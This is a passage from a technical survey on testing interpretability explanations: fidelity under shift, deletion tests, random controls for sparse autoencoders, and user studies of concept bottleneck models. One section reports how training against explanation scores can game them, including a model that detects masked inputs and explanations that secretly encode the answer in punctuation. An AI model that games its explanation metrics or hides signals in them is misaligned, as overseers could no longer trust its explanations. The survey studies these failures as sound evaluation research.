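The tree's fidelity would fall from 95% to 17% in a clinic where every patient has kidney disease and the mix of ages is the same, even though neither the tree nor the network had changed. A harder test therefore measures fidelity on shifted data, which are inputs that differ systematically from those used to fit the explanation.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers that had learned to close nested brackets of 20 types. They simplified the attention layer that finds the matching open bracket by reducing its queries and keys to four dimensions. The simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but often gave different answers on new ones, where the original was still almost always right. Someone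 who studied only the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

Another simplification erred in the opposite direction and would have made the network look more reliable than it was. It made each token attend to only one earlier token, and it matched the original network except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better.

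Friedman and colleagues found the same problem in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. One attention head helped copy words that had appeared earlier. When the researchers reduced its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time in Java, but as little as 61% of the time in programming languages outside its training data. Java code with deeper nesting showed no such gap. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time, so simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger errors.

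Tree regularization can fail in the same way, because it fits its tree to the network's predictions on the training inputs. Testing on shifted data can reveal such a failure, but only for the shifts that researchers try.

### Deletion tests

Fidelity measures whether two models give the same answers, not whether they reach them in the same way. Deletion tests remove parts of the network itself. A part is *sufficient* if the output stays the same when researchers remove everything else, and *necessary* if the output changes when they remove only that part.

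A part of a network can be sufficient for an output without being necessary. Suppose an alarm sounds when either of two sensors detects smoke, and both detect it. Removing one sensor doesn't stop the alarm, even though the alarm uses both. If an alarm instead needs both sensors, each is necessary and neither is sufficient. Networks often contain backup routes, as the first alarm does, so a part may contribute to the output even if removing it changes nothing.

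The result also depends on which connections the researchers delete. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues compared two tests of whether a circuit is sufficient. The loose test keeps every outgoing connection of each component that sends information within the circuit, while the strict test keeps only the connections that the circuit lists. The loose test raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so much of that accuracy came from connections outside the circuit.

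Even a strict deletion can put the network in a state it never encountered in training. For example, pruning on Drori's nonsense task produced a working circuit that the full model didn't use.

### Predicting the effect of a change

A stronger test is to use the explanation to predict the effect of a specific change, and then make the change. The one-fork tree predicts that deleting kidney disease from a 60-year-old's record will not change the recommended dose. But the network would switch its recommendation from reduced to standard, so this one patient refutes the tree. The test is strongest when nobody used that kind of change to find the explanation, as when researchers correctly predicted that OpenAI's bracket circuit would fail on long nested lists.

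Researchers can also test a network's internal steps. They propose an algorithm that the network might be using and match each step of the algorithm to a group of units. Then they copy those units' values from one run into another, make the same swap in the algorithm, and check whether the two outputs agree. A perfect score means every swap had the predicted effect.

But a perfect score doesn't mean that the explanation is the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is on, then that they aren't both on. Another checks whether only the first input is on or only the second is. Both give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

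Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on its own, and each circuit's units had an average of 536 consistent readings. They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping values. Both fitted the network, and 159 ways of matching them to it scored perfectly.

Larger networks had more explanations, with the median number of circuit readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had fewer spare units for each function. These are toy networks, but part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s also contained 3,209 valid circuits.

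Méloux and colleagues point out that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but give identical predictions. It matters more to someone who wants to know which steps the network actually takes.

### How much do explanations vary in practice?

Circuits that look different can do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five language models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections but worked on one another's prompts. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of their performance. The same procedure did detect a difference in six small models that used two separate mechanisms, so it wasn't simply insensitive to differences.

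In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found much more serious disagreement. He searched GPT-2 for the circuit behind one language task, varying seven of the analyst's choices, such as how to delete a component and how to score the result. He took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and he summarized each circuit in a short statement of its size and the layers it mainly used. Two analysts with different settings would reach different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behavior in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late ones.

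When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and looked only at their layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits, so the search had found something real. But the circuits also behaved differently from one another, so they were not just different descriptions of one mechanism. The results may differ from those for the copying circuits because Bayat Makou and colleagues used a single search procedure, while Mahale mixed many. Each study covered only one or two tasks.

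Some of this variation may be noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) separates circuits that change because the analyst used too few examples, where more data can help, from those that would remain ambiguous even with unlimited data.

Sparse autoencoders also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that autoencoders with about 131,000 features that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets the standard that separate training runs on unlimited data should yield approximately the same features.

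Built-in methods remove some of the ambiguity. The design of a bottleneck model specifies the position and form of its concept layer, so researchers don't have to search for it, but they still need to test what each score means.

### Random controls

Random controls can accompany any of the other tests, and they show how well a meaningless explanation would score. Without that comparison, a score of 0.87 means little. The scrambled CLIP ratings and randomly paired attention heads in earlier experiments were such controls.

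*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) fixed parts of sparse autoencoders at or near random values and trained the rest. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on how easily a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90), on finding known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and on making targeted changes to a model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72).

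However, some controls were more random than others. In the most successful one, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. That still lets a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a useful feature at right angles to the start. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the score for changing factual answers fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Training the directions therefore helps, but less than the usual scores suggest.

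Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial hidden states from 3,200 known features. When some features appeared more often than others, as they realistically would, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly those that appeared most often, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43% of the features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, and don't conclude that the method is useless.

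Another test randomizes the network instead of the explainer. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Especially in larger models, the features were often about as easy to describe as those from trained models, even though a random model has learned nothing. Measuring the range of words that features responded to did separate the two. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models than in random ones, where they mostly responded to one or a few.

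### When the explanation score is part of the loss

In training-time methods, the gradient steps that improve the explanation score also change the network, so training may raise the score without making the network any easier to understand.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that this is possible with two common deletion scores for explanations that mark the important words in a text:

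comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the marked words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(marked words alone)

Here p is the probability of the predicted class. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency gap near zero. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.7 without the marked words and to 0.6 with only the marked words, so comprehensiveness is 0.2 and the sufficiency gap is 0.3.

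The model could learn to recognize incomplete texts. If it outputs 0.1 whenever the marked words are missing and 0.9 when it receives only those words, comprehensiveness rises to 0.8 and the sufficiency gap falls to zero. Its predictions for complete reviews and the words it marks in them stay the same. Hsia and colleagues used this kind of loophole to improve both scores greatly.

They also defeated EVAL-X, a pair of measures meant to prevent such tricks, by using explanations that secretly encode the answer. For instance, an explainer could mark a comma in every positive review and a period in every negative one. A second model could then predict the class perfectly from the marked symbols, even though a person would learn nothing from them.

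Concept leakage is a similar problem, because it can occur even when concept accuracy is high. The one-question tree for mushrooms is another example, since it had an excellent path length but explained very little.

### Ways to guard against inflated scores

Some properties, such as the exact sum in Steerling-8B, follow from a model's structure, so they can't be faked during training. The training with masks that Madsen and colleagues rely on should also discourage the trick with incomplete reviews, because a model that reacted strangely to a mask would predict text badly. Neither safeguard ensures that the concepts have the right names.

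Another safeguard is to test the model on something the loss doesn't reward. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, for example, trained students to match heat maps, then measured their accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds. They also found that when a vision transformer learned from a convolutional network's maps, its own maps began to move with the image under shifts of a few pixels, which is a property such transformers usually lack.

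A held-out measure works only if researchers choose it before they see the results. Otherwise, they can pick whichever test makes the explanation look best. Mahale fixed his analysis plan in advance. He also found that agreeing on one measure isn't enough, because the statements about GPT-2 still differed in 59% of pairs when every analyst used the same one.

Post-hoc tools can also check a built-in explanation. In an audit by Saralajew and colleagues, blurring the relevant part of a bird barely changed the matching concept score. This fault had not been visible from the model's concept scores alone. Checking built-in explanations this way follows the standard that Jacovi and Goldberg ask for, but post-hoc tools also have weaknesses, so the checks need random controls.

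### Do built-in explanations help people?

People's judgments can't replace these tests. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works. Human studies such as the one on Steerling-8B's concept names measure whether explanations are understandable or useful, not whether they are true.

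The largest recent study of usefulness had 705 participants. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to identify fraudulent emails and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. Each person classified ten items, and the concept bottleneck was right about eight of them. It used six concepts for each task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The table shows the participants' accuracy, in percent:

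| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Its answer | 81 | 79 |
| Its answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| The same, with concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

Both groups that saw the concepts did significantly better than people working alone, but not significantly better than people who saw only the model's answer. Someone who always followed the model would have scored 80%. The concepts were more useful when the model was wrong about an email. In those cases, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the answer.

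Participants mostly changed concept values that were wrong. When classifying birds, they changed 33% of the incorrect values and 5% of the correct ones. They classified 88% of birds correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. For emails, where concepts such as time pressure are more subjective, changing them made no significant difference.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, a barely significant improvement over the group that saw only the model's answer. The remaining participants may have been more motivated, although Bogani and colleagues note that the same exclusion made no difference for emails. The bird images also favored the model, because the researchers chose ones where every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand.

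*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller studies. In one, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the model's concepts, such as the total value of a hand, raised accuracy from 85% to 91% with an accurate model and from 78% to 81% with a less accurate one. Being able to change the concepts did not significantly raise accuracy further. Each of the eight groups had only 13 people.

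In the other study, 12 doctors with expertise in skin disease diagnosed ten images each. On images where they changed no concepts, they agreed with the model 82% of the time, although the model was right about only 70% of all the images. Where they changed concepts, they agreed with the model's original answer 66% of the time. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts helps people avoid trusting the model too much. But the doctors may have changed concepts mainly when they already doubted the answer.

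These results also cast doubt on simulated corrections like those of Koh and colleagues. Participants in Furby's studies often made the concept scores more accurate, but this mostly didn't improve the model's final answers, except with the less accurate blackjack model, perhaps because people corrected the concepts they considered important, while the model gave more weight to others.

People can also try to correct a model permanently by removing concepts it shouldn't use. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task, but the study had only six sessions. Neither Bogani's nor Furby's team asked participants to predict the model's output on a new input, which would have tested more directly whether the concepts helped them understand the model.
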